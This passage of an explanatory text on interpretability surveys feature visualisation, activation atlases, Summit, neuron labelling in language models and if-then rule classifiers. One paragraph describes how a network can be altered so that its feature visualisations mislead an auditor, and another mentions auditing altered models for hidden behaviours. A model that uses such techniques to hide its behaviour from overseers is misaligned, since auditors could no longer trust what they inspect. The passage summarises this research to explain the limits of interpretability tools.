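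2. Project these lists to two dimensions, so that similar lists lie close together.
3. Lay a grid over the result and average the lists in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualisation for each cell, using the average combination of activations as the target instead of a single neuron.

The result looks like a map of small pictures, with fur in one region and wheels in another. A viewer can see what kinds of thing the layer distinguishes and which ones it represents similarly. Distances on the map are only a rough guide to similarity, because two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances between lists of several hundred numbers. Each cell also shows an average, which can hide differences between the images it is based on, as the flat PD curve did in the depression trial.

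An atlas can nonetheless give researchers something to test. In Carter's atlas of how a network tells woks from frying pans, noodles appeared among the features associated with woks. When the researchers pasted noodles into the corner of photographs of frying pans, the network often changed its answer to "wok". The experiment established the flaw, but the researchers probably wouldn't have thought to try noodles without the atlas.

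### Systems for exploring a network

Visual analytics systems are interactive programs that combine several such views. CNNVis, an early example, draws a convolutional network as a graph. It groups similar neurons into clusters, bundles the connections between them, and shows the average activations for each class, so developers can see which clusters are active for each class. However, users cannot give it their own examples. In *ACTIVIS*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) considered this a serious gap.

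Kahng and colleagues designed ActiVis with over 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, beginning in April 2016. The Facebook staff said they either followed a few familiar examples through a model or compared whole groups of examples, such as articles on different topics. ActiVis supports both approaches with one table, in which each column is a neuron, each row is a single example or the average of a group, and darker cells mean stronger activation. A scatter plot next to the table shows the examples projected to two dimensions. Facebook added the system to its internal machine learning platform.

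Kahng and colleagues illustrate ActiVis with a model that sorts questions into six types. The model misclassifies many questions about numbers as requests for a description, and the user notices that these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user adds all the "What is" questions as a new row and finds no clear pattern of activation, which suggests that the model hasn't learned to tell the different kinds of "What is" question apart. ActiVis helps a developer find a group of cases that the model handles badly, but the developer has to decide which group to check.

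Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, set out to summarise how a network represents an entire class. They objected that earlier overviews, including atlases, had various shortcomings, one of which was to show activations without the connections that produce them. Summit therefore computes two summaries. Activation aggregation finds the channels that matter for a class:

1. Run every image of the class through the network, and record the highest value in each channel's activation map.
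2. Within each layer, divide these values by their total, so that they add up to 1 for the image.
3. Starting with the strongest channel, mark channels until they account for 3% of the total.
4. Count how many images of the class gave each channel a mark.

In a layer of 500 channels, the average share is 0.2%, so each image marks at most about 15 channels, and fewer if some are very active.

Neuron-influence aggregation finds the connections between channels in neighbouring layers. A channel's activation map is a sum of contributions, one from each channel in the layer before. (The constant and the final function come afterwards.) If $X_i$ is the map of channel $i$ in the earlier layer and $K_{ij}$ holds the weights that channel $j$ applies to it, the contribution is $X_i * K_{ij}$, where $*$ means sliding the weights across the map. Summit takes the highest value as the influence:

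$$\text{influence}(i, j) = \max\,(X_i * K_{ij})$$

For each image and each channel $j$, it marks the five earlier channels with the most influence on $j$, then counts the marks over all images of the class.

Summit then treats the channels as points and the influences as links, and picks out the most important points with a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. It displays the selected channels layer by layer, each with its feature visualisation, and draws lines for the strongest influences. When the user points at a channel, Summit shows ten patches of real photographs that activate it most.

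Hohman and colleagues tried this on InceptionV1, which accurately classifies photographs of tench, a yellow-brown fish. The early layers of the tench graph contained no channels for fish or water, but many for fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish scales first appeared in a middle layer, and even these covered only the body of the fish, not its eyes, face or fins. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding up the catch. The graph for lionfish, which people avoid holding because of their venomous spines, had no channels for people.

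The comparison with lionfish makes the explanation convincing, but the graph doesn't show how much the prediction depends on the hands. Measuring that would take an experiment like the one with the noodles, such as removing the hands from photographs of tench. High counts can also mislead. In Summit, five channels were highly active whatever the class, including one that responded to the frame of the image. Hohman and colleagues had to remove all five and recompute all the graphs.

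### Do feature visualisations help people predict a unit?

For more than a decade after Erhan's proposal, researchers judged feature visualisations mostly by eye. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested them on people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated that channel. The references were either visualisations made with Olah's method or the ImageNet photographs that produced the most extreme activations. The researchers had intended the photographs only as a baseline.

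The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Restricting the test to channels that Olah's team had singled out as easy to interpret made no significant difference. In another experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people. With one reference image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65% for visualisations and 73% for photographs.

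In a 2021 experiment, feature visualisations helped people judge which part of a photograph excited a unit, but only a little, and they had no measurable advantage over photographs or other reference images. Defenders of feature visualisation could argue that it should have an advantage on this task, because photographs mix up causes. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two excites a unit, whereas an optimised image should contain only what matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 crowd workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy excited the unit more. People who had seen visualisations were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who had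 seen photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60% for those who had seen no reference images.

Both experiments used InceptionV1, which was old by then. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. Participants were more accurate with photographs than with visualisations for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, although some had many times as many weights or had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. Participants scored about 80% with photographs when they had to choose between the ImageNet images that excited a unit most and least. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the images were less extreme, so they had learned what excites a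 unit most but little about how it responds to other images.

Better pictures might change this. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later test with 174 participants that compared Olah's images, Fel's images and no images. The kind of visualisation significantly affected how often people chose correctly. The test didn't include plain photographs, so it doesn't show whether the newer method does better than they do.

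### What the maximum leaves out

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether feature visualisations can be wrong. They first altered InceptionV1 to make its visualisations misleading, by adding a small classifier that detects whether the network is processing a natural photograph or an image being optimised. This is easy because the optimised image starts as noise. A new unit then behaves like the "feather" unit for photographs and like a "donut" unit for everything else, so its visualisation shows a donut even though it responds to feathers in photographs. They did this for the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use this method to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relied on visualisations.

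Sabotage is presumably rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the unaltered network. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for a cat visualisation resembled those for photographs of cats no more than those for photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

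The mathematical part of the paper explains why no cleverer optimisation can remove the problem. A perfect feature visualisation gives the input where a function is highest, and perhaps the one where it is lowest, but many different functions share both. For inputs between 0 and 1, take

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = x^{10}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, with the same values there, so their visualisations are identical. At $x = 0.8$, however, $f$ is 0.8 and $g$ is about 0.11, so someone who has seen only the visualisations cannot tell whether the activation is near the top or the bottom of its range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only increase, nobody can use the visualisations alone to guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between the lowest and highest values. A better guarantee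 requires strong further knowledge, for instance that the function is a straight line in one variable.

The theorem concerns the worst case. The people in Borowski's experiment did far better than chance, so visualisations of units in real networks are evidently more informative than in that case. Still, the theorem shows that successful optimisation alone is not enough reason to trust a visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images too.

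### Single neurons in language models

For a language model, the counterpart of a feature visualisation is usually a label. Researchers collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and a person or another model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Until recently, most of the field considered this a poor method. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

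The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Researchers therefore trained second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to re-express the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and labelled the features. But a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network, so it raises the same worry about fidelity as a surrogate model.

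Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the early examples of superposition. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, while about 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

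Cammarata attributes part of the change to better tools and part to better networks. The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed hopelessly mixed, but Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of its neurons easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, with the same size and training data. Much of the apparent mixing in language models comes from the way neurons grow during training. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A list of its strongest inputs looks arbitrary to anyone who has not watched it develop. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing.

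A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer tests. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and another model used them to tell passages that excite a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. With the descriptions, the agents could also write text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which amounts to feature visualisation in prose. These are good results, but random text is an easy comparison, and a model's accuracy as judge doesn't establish how well people would do. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

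In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what each neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. They did so because a neuron of this kind, whenever it is active, adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the model's running state. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel. It pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

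This example reconciles much of the older evidence with the new, because a neuron can respond to a thorough mixture of inputs and still have a simple effect. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects superposition in the running state, where the need for compression is greater, and not in the neurons.

### What a label on one neuron is worth

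The 2026 findings make pictures and labels of single neurons more trustworthy than they seemed a few years earlier, but the labels need to describe more than the inputs that most activate a neuron. An automated description of the "John" neuron, written from the text that activates it, did not mention John and so left out the one thing the neuron does consistently.

Labels also fit strong activations better than weak ones. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is among the highest 3% or lowest 3% of the values they produce, and that labels are most precise there. This weakens the objection that a maximum reveals little about the rest of a function, because the rest may affect the model's output less. The objection still has some force, because the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9% when Tigges and colleagues switched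 off the weakest 92.2% of activations.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining a single word of a large model's output would mean reading a very long list of labels.

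A method might also produce a convincing label for anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A label that passes a test of prediction is therefore much more trustworthy than one that only sounds right, and the test should include a random network for comparison.

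These pictures are global in that they describe a unit, a layer or a class over many inputs, rather than a single prediction. But most show what a network represents, and very few show what it will predict. Fidelity is not defined for a feature visualisation or an atlas, because neither makes predictions. In the experiments with people, the participants had to make the predictions themselves, and they predicted only the activation of one unit, not the network's output.

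In a second study by Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), labelled neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Summit's graph for tench comes closest to describing how a network reaches a class, but it also leaves out the conditions under which the network predicts "tench". The claim "if the photograph shows fingers and brown scales, the network predicts tench" would supply those conditions, and anyone with a set of photographs could count how often it holds.

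## How can if-then rules describe a whole model?

An if-then rule joins one or more predicates with "and", and gives the class that the model predicts when all of them hold. A predicate is one condition on one feature, such as "income is at least 40,000". The rule "if the photograph shows fingers and brown scales, the network predicts tench" has two predicates, so it describes only the photographs that show both. Describing a whole model usually takes several rules and a convention for combining them. The usual conventions are the decision tree, the decision list and the decision set.

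### One classifier in three forms

Suppose a bank's model predicts default for applicants who have missed a payment and earn less than 40,000, and repayment for everyone else. In a decision tree, each branch of questions ends in a class:

- Has the applicant missed a payment?
  - No: repay.
  - Yes: is the income at least 40,000?
    - Yes: repay.
    - No: default.

In a decision list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed:

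1. If no missed payment, then repay.
2. Else if income at least 40,000, then repay.
3. Else default.

A decision set has no order, and each rule is meant to make sense on its own:

- If no missed payment, then repay.
- If income at least 40,000, then repay.
- If missed payment and income under 40,000, then default.

The tree, the list and the set agree on the class of every possible applicant. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that a set can reproduce the boundaries of any tree or list. To turn a tree into a set, one writes a rule for each path from the first question to an end point. To turn a list into a set, one adds to each rule the condition that no earlier rule applies. This can multiply the rules, because "not both A and B" means "not A or not B", and a rule can only contain "and", so it has to be split in two.

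The forms can differ a good deal in length. Suppose instead that the bank predicts default for applicants who have a missed payment and a large loan, and also for those who have a low income and no job. A list or a set needs two rules of two predicates each, plus a default class for everyone else. A tree needs questions about income and employment in two separate places, because an applicant can fail the first condition on either the missed payment or the loan size. It needs seven end points, and some applicants have to answer four questions. This is an instance of a 1987 result by the computer scientist Ronald Rivest. As *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) summarises it, lists with at most $k$ predicates per rule can express everything that trees of depth $k$ can, and more. An advantage of trees is that a reader can see the whole model in one diagram.

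### The cost of order

Lakkaraju and colleagues print a decision list that they learned from medical records. Its first three rules are:

1. If respiratory illness and smoker and age at least 50, then lung cancer.
2. Else if at risk of depression, then depression.
3. Else if BMI at least 0.2 and age at least 60, then diabetes.

The third rule applies only to patients who matched neither earlier rule, so its full condition is "not (respiratory illness and smoker and age at least 50), and not at risk of depression, and BMI at least 0.2, and age at least 60". A doctor who used the third rule alone would also apply it to smokers with a respiratory illness, for whom the model predicts lung cancer.

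The problem gets worse as the list gets longer. The sixth rule predicts depression for patients with a disposition to tiredness, but only if the five earlier conditions are false. To work out which patients the model classifies as depressed, a reader has to combine the second, fourth and sixth rules with all the rules above them. Lakkaraju and colleagues object that some classes are described only by the cases left over after other classes have been assigned, and they ran a user study to test how this affects readers.

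Clark and Boswell made this complaint in 1991 in *Rule Induction with CN2*, using the example of a list that begins "if feathers, then bird; else if two legs, then human". The second rule is false on its own, because birds also have two legs.

The order of the rules does not matter when they all predict the same class. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule list that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else. Shuffling the three rules would not change any prediction, so the list is also a decision set.

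However, rules for one class explain the other class poorly. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) observe in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* that the explanation for a "no" is the negation of the entire set of rules. Such an explanation is manageable with three rules but not with thirty.

### Defaults and ties

Dropping the order of the rules creates two new problems. A case may satisfy no rule, or it may satisfy rules for different classes. An ordered list avoids the second problem because only the first matching rule counts. Clark and Niblett (1989) recognised in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* that both ordered and unordered rules sacrifice some comprehensibility.

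A case that satisfies no rule gets a default class. This is usually the most common class, but Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest the rarest class for problems such as fraud detection, where missing a case is costly. The default can decide a large share of cases. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) report that their method's average coverage was more than 2.5 times that of the next best algorithm. If coverage means the share of all cases that satisfy a rule, it cannot exceed 100%, so the next best algorithm left more than 60% of cases to the default on average.

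Conflicts between rules call for a tie-break. In the decision set that Lakkaraju and colleagues learned from the medical records, one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers of at least 50 with a respiratory illness, and another predicts diabetes for smokers of at least 60 with a BMI of at least 0.2. A 65-year-old can easily satisfy both. The model then follows the rule with the higher F1 score on the training data, where

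$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that belong to the class it predicts, and recall is the share of cases in that class that satisfy the rule. Lakkaraju and colleagues needed either the default or the tie-break for 14% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset. The rules alone do not determine the prediction in these cases, although the researchers call them infrequent.

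Clark and Boswell let all the matching rules vote. Each rule records how many training cases of each class satisfied it, and the model adds up these counts. Suppose an ostrich satisfies three rules. Two are for "bird", with counts of 13 and 20 birds and no elephants. The third is for "elephant", with 2 birds and 10 elephants. The totals are 35 birds and 10 elephants, so the model predicts "bird". On 12 datasets, unordered rules were on average 2 percentage points more accurate than ordered ones, perhaps because several rules can correct a bad one. But the unordered sets were about twice as large as the ordered lists, and when several rules vote, no single rule explains the prediction.

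### Do tie-breaks bring the order back?

In *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2022) argue that most rule sets called unordered still rely on an order among their rules. Suppose one rule predicts flu for patients with a fever, and a higher-ranked rule predicts dysentery for patients with blood in the stool. When the model predicts flu, the full reason is that the patient has a fever and no blood in the stool. Ranking rules by F1 score or accuracy therefore adds the same hidden negations as ordering them in a list does.

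A second paper, *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024), develops the argument with rules about flight delays. One rule gives flights in winter snow a 0.72 probability of delay, and another gives evening flights from large hubs 0.35. If the snow rule ranks higher, the evening rule's 0.35 holds only when no higher-ranked rule applies. A reader can see the order of the rules in a list, but a ranked set shows neither the ranking nor the overlaps, so this dependence is harder to trace.

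Their remedy is to estimate each rule's probabilities from all the cases that satisfy it, whether or not they satisfy other rules. A case that satisfies several rules gets the class shares among all training cases that satisfy at least one of them. For example, suppose 100 flights satisfy the snow rule and 72 of them are late, 300 satisfy the evening rule and 105 are late, and 20 satisfy both, of which 15 are late. For a snowy evening flight from a hub, the model predicts

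$$P(\text{delay}) = \frac{72 + 105 - 15}{100 + 300 - 20} = \frac{162}{380} \approx 0.43$$

Yang and van Leeuwen argue against making a separate estimate for the overlap, even though 15 of the 20 most similar flights were late, because overlaps usually contain too few cases for this to be reliable. They add that a separate estimate would make the overlap an exception to both rules, so neither rule would hold as written. They also prove that disagreement between overlapping rules always makes the model's probabilities somewhat less accurate. Training therefore favours sets whose overlapping rules give similar probabilities, in which case any one of the rules is a fair explanation.

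The remedy makes exceptions awkward to express. Suppose one rule covers everyone with a missed payment, and a narrower one covers people with a missed payment and an income over 100,000. The 2022 version uses only the narrower rule for people both rules cover, so the broader rule again has an unstated exception. The 2024 version pools the cases of both rules, but that pool is identical to the broader rule's cases, so the narrower rule never changes a prediction. For the exception to affect predictions, an analyst has to add "income at most 100,000" to the broader rule. The default class still depends on every rule, because it applies only to cases that no rule covers.

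### How algorithms learn rules

The oldest family of algorithms learns one rule at a time. Clark and Niblett's CN2 starts with a condition that every case satisfies and adds predicates to it, keeping several of the best candidates at each step. When it finds a good rule, it adds the rule to the end of the list, removes the cases that satisfy it, and starts again on the rest. CN2 minimises the entropy of each rule, a measure of how mixed the classes of its cases are, and rejects rules whose success could easily be due to chance.

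Entropy favours tiny rules. A rule with five cases, all from one class, beats a rule with 1,000 cases from one class and one from another, although the second is far more trustworthy. Clark and Boswell therefore replaced entropy with an estimate of accuracy on new cases,

$$\frac{n_c + 1}{n + k}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases that satisfy the rule, $n_c$ the number of those in the predicted class, and $k$ the number of classes. With two classes, the small rule scores 85.7% and the large one 99.8%. This change alone raised CN2's average accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

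*Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER, which also grows one rule at a time but prunes each rule using data reserved for pruning. According to the documentation of Weka, a collection of machine learning software, RIPPER works through the classes from the rarest to the most common. It stops adding rules for a class when the description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rules and their mistakes, rises too far above its minimum. Cohen found that RIPPER's error rates matched or beat those of an established rule learner on 22 of 37 problems, and that it could handle hundreds of thousands of cases. But neither CN2 nor RIPPER guarantees the best possible set of rules.

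A second family of methods first collects candidate rules and then selects from them. *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Hsu and Ma, 1998) proposed one such method, CBA. It finds every rule whose support (the share of all cases that satisfy the rule and belong to its class) and confidence (the rule's precision) are above set minimums. It then ranks these rules mainly by confidence, builds a list from them, and cuts the list off where the training error is lowest.

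Bayesian methods also begin with mined candidates, but score the list as a whole. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, look for lists with a high posterior probability:

$$p(\text{list} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{labels} \mid \text{list, features}) \times p(\text{list})$$

The first factor is higher for lists that fit the data better. The second is a prior that favours few rules and few predicates per rule, and the user can set the expected number of each. The algorithm explores possible lists by adding, removing and moving rules at random, and visits the probable ones most often.

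For the Titanic, the method gave adult men a 21% chance of survival, then third-class passengers 44%, first-class passengers 96% and everyone else 88%. Although the second rule's printed condition is just "third class", its 44% applies only to women and children, because the first rule already covers adult men. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2015) took a similar approach to sets of rules for a single class in *Or's of And's for Interpretable Classification, with Application to Context-Aware Recommender Systems*.

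More recent algorithms can sometimes prove that no better model exists. CORELS, from Angelino and colleagues, minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. Checking every list would take far too long, but CORELS can skip many of them because later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the best list so far scores 0.34, and three rules have already misclassified 32% of the cases, every list that begins with those three rules must score at least $0.32 + 3 \times 0.01 = 0.35$, so CORELS can discard all those lists without checking them.

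On problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The proof holds only for the training data, the chosen $\lambda$ and the mined candidate rules. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that CORELS remains limited to data with few features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

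*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) presents an algorithm that learns a set of rules for one class without mining. It minimises the number of class members that satisfy no rule plus the total number of rules that non-members satisfy. A fixed limit on the total number of rules and predicates keeps the set short. The algorithm starts with a few rules, finds the best solution using those, and then searches for a new rule that would improve it. When it can prove that none exists, it has a bound on how much better any rule set could be. It gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven of 15 datasets, and no rival did so on more than two. It could guarantee the best set only for small datasets, roughly those with under 2,000 cases and a few hundred yes-or-no features.

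Yu and colleagues look for the smallest decision set that classifies every training case correctly. They use a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Their formula can be satisfied only if such a decision set of size $N$ exists, and they raise $N$ from 1 until the solver finds a solution. Size is the total number of predicates plus one for each rule. They object to counting rules alone, because three rules of 100 predicates each are probably harder to understand than five rules of 20. Another version allows some errors in exchange for a smaller set.

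### Thresholds, interactions and readable predicates

The cases that satisfy a rule fill a box in the space of features. With income and age as the axes, "income under 30,000 and age at least 50" describes a rectangle. Rules therefore suit models whose predictions change abruptly at a threshold, such as a bank's minimum income. They also suit interactions, including those among three or more features, which an additive model with pairwise terms can only approximate. If default requires a low income, a missed payment and a large loan together, one rule with three predicates expresses this exactly.

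Rules describe gradual effects less well. If the risk of stroke rises steadily with age, a set of rules has to approximate the slope in steps, and a closer approximation needs more rules. Diagonal boundaries cause the same problem. If a bank refuses loans larger than half the applicant's income, the boundary is a diagonal line on a plot of loan size against income, and rules that test the two separately can only approximate it in steps. But if the analyst adds the ratio of loan size to income as a feature, one predicate is enough.

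The choice of predicates affects how short the rules can be and determines whether anyone can understand them. Many rule learners accept only yes-or-no features, so the analyst has to divide numerical features into ranges first. Letham and colleagues suggest ranges that people already use, such as ages 40 to 49.

The medical rules of Lakkaraju and colleagues are less helpful in this respect. One includes the condition "BMI at least 0.2". Adult BMIs are far higher than 0.2 on the ordinary scale, so the values must have been rescaled, and a doctor could not apply the condition without knowing how. Another rule predicts lung cancer from high blood pressure and "Risk-LungCancer = Yes". The words are familiar, but the rule explains little unless the reader knows how that risk was assessed.

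A set of rules for classifying photographs could be short and accurate, yet a person could learn nothing from it if it used valid predicates like "pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6". "Shows fingers" is a much better predicate, but someone has to decide whether each photograph shows fingers. If a second model does this, its mistakes become part of the explanation.

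## How do interpretable decision sets choose their rules?

Interpretable decision sets are built by first collecting candidate rules and then selecting from them. Most earlier methods of this kind selected rules with heuristics, such as ranking them by confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead defined a score that rewards both accuracy and readability, and searched for the set of rules with the highest score.

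### Collecting the candidates

The candidates come from Apriori, a standard algorithm that finds every combination of predicates above a minimum support. Support is the share of all cases that satisfy the combination, whatever their class. A combination can't be more common than any of its parts, so Apriori counts single predicates and discards the rare ones, builds pairs from the rest, discards the rare pairs, and continues with triples. Lakkaraju and colleagues set the minimum at 1%, so in their data on 150,743 patients a combination had to hold for at least 1,508 people.

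The method then pairs every combination with every class. Filip and Kliegr (2019) point out in *PyIDS* that CBA keeps only the rules above a minimum confidence, whereas interpretable decision sets have no such filter. With six diseases, "smoker and age at least 60" produces six candidate rules, and most of them are bad. The extra rules give the selection step more to choose from but also make it slower.

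The minimum support limits how precise rules for rare classes can be. If a cancer affects 0.3% of patients, a rule that predicts it and covers at least 1% of patients can be right at most 30% of the time. Lowering the minimum allows more precise rules but can enormously increase the number of candidates. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, object more generally that frequent combinations make poor candidates, because a combination can be frequent just by joining common conditions that are unrelated to each other or to the class. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Decision Rule Sets*, add that mining in advance may discard an essential rule before the selection begins. Their algorithm searches for a new rule at each step, like the column generation method of Dash and colleagues.

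### The seven terms of the score

Let $N$ be the number of training cases, $M$ the number of combinations that Apriori found, and $L$ the number of predicates in the longest one. The score of a set of rules $R$ is

$$F(R) = \lambda_1 f_1(R) + \lambda_2 f_2(R) + \dots + \lambda_7 f_7(R)$$

where the weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_7$ are zero or positive. The seven terms are:

| Term | Formula | What it favours |
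|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $M$ − number of rules | few rules |
| $f_2$ | $LM$ − total number of predicates | short rules |
| $f_3$ | $NM^2$ − total overlap between rules for the same class | little repetition |
| $f_4$ | $NM^2$ − total overlap between rules for different classes | few conflicts |
| $f_5$ | number of classes with at least one rule | a description of every class |
| $f_6$ | $NM$ − number of wrongly covered cases, added up over the rules | precise rules |
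| $f_7$ | number of cases that at least one rule covers correctly | high recall |

A rule covers a case correctly if the case satisfies the rule and belongs to the class the rule predicts. The total overlap for $f_3$ is the number of cases that satisfy both rules in a pair, summed over all pairs that predict the same class. The overlap for $f_4$ is the same sum over pairs that predict different classes. Having two terms lets an analyst penalise conflicts more heavily than repetition.

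As printed, the overlap sums include each rule's overlap with itself, which would penalise a rule for covering any cases at all. This is probably a mistake, because the paper's separate measure of overlap divides by the number of pairs of different rules. The calculations below use only pairs of different rules.

Five of the terms are a constant minus a penalty. The constants keep every term from going below zero. They are the same for every set, so they don't affect which set is best, but they greatly affect what the method can guarantee.

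### Two rule sets for ten patients

Ten invented patients are enough to compute the score by hand.

| Patient | Over 60 | High BMI | Exercises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | diabetes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | diabetes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | diabetes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | diabetes |
| 5 | yes | no | no | diabetes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | healthy |
| 7 | no | no | yes | healthy |
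| 8 | no | no | yes | healthy |
| 9 | yes | no | yes | healthy |
| 10 | no | no | no | healthy |

The "BMI set" has two rules:

- If high BMI, then diabetes.
- If no high BMI, then healthy.

The "exercise set" has three:

- If over 60 and high BMI, then diabetes.
- If no exercise, then diabetes.
- If exercise, then healthy.

Suppose Apriori found only the five combinations that appear in these rules. Then $N = 10$, $M = 5$ and $L = 2$, and with every weight equal to 1 the scores are:

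| Term | BMI set | Exercise set |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| $f_2$ | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| $f_3$ | 250 − 0 = 250 | 250 − 2 = 248 |
| $f_4$ | 250 − 0 = 250 | 250 − 1 = 249 |
| $f_5$ | 2 | 2 |
| $f_6$ | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| $f_7$ | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 569 | 564 |

Each set covers two patients wrongly. The exercise set covers one more patient correctly, but it is longer and its rules overlap. Patients 1 and 2 satisfy both of its diabetes rules, and patient 3 satisfies a rule for diabetes and the rule for healthy people. The BMI set therefore scores higher. If the analyst raises $\lambda_7$ above 6 and leaves the other weights at 1, the exercise set scores higher instead.

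An empty set of rules scores 565, the sum of the constants, so with equal weights the exercise set scores worse than having no rules. All three scores are within 1% of each other because the constants make up nearly all of each total.

### Diminishing returns

Five combinations and two classes give ten candidate rules and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets, so a computer could score them all. With 100 candidates there are about $10^{30}$ sets. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast in every case.

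Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this by using a property of the score called submodularity, or diminishing returns. A function $F$ is submodular if adding a rule $r$ to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If $A$ is a subset of $B$ and $r$ is in neither,

$$F(A \cup \{r\}) - F(A) \;\geq\; F(B \cup \{r\}) - F(B)$$

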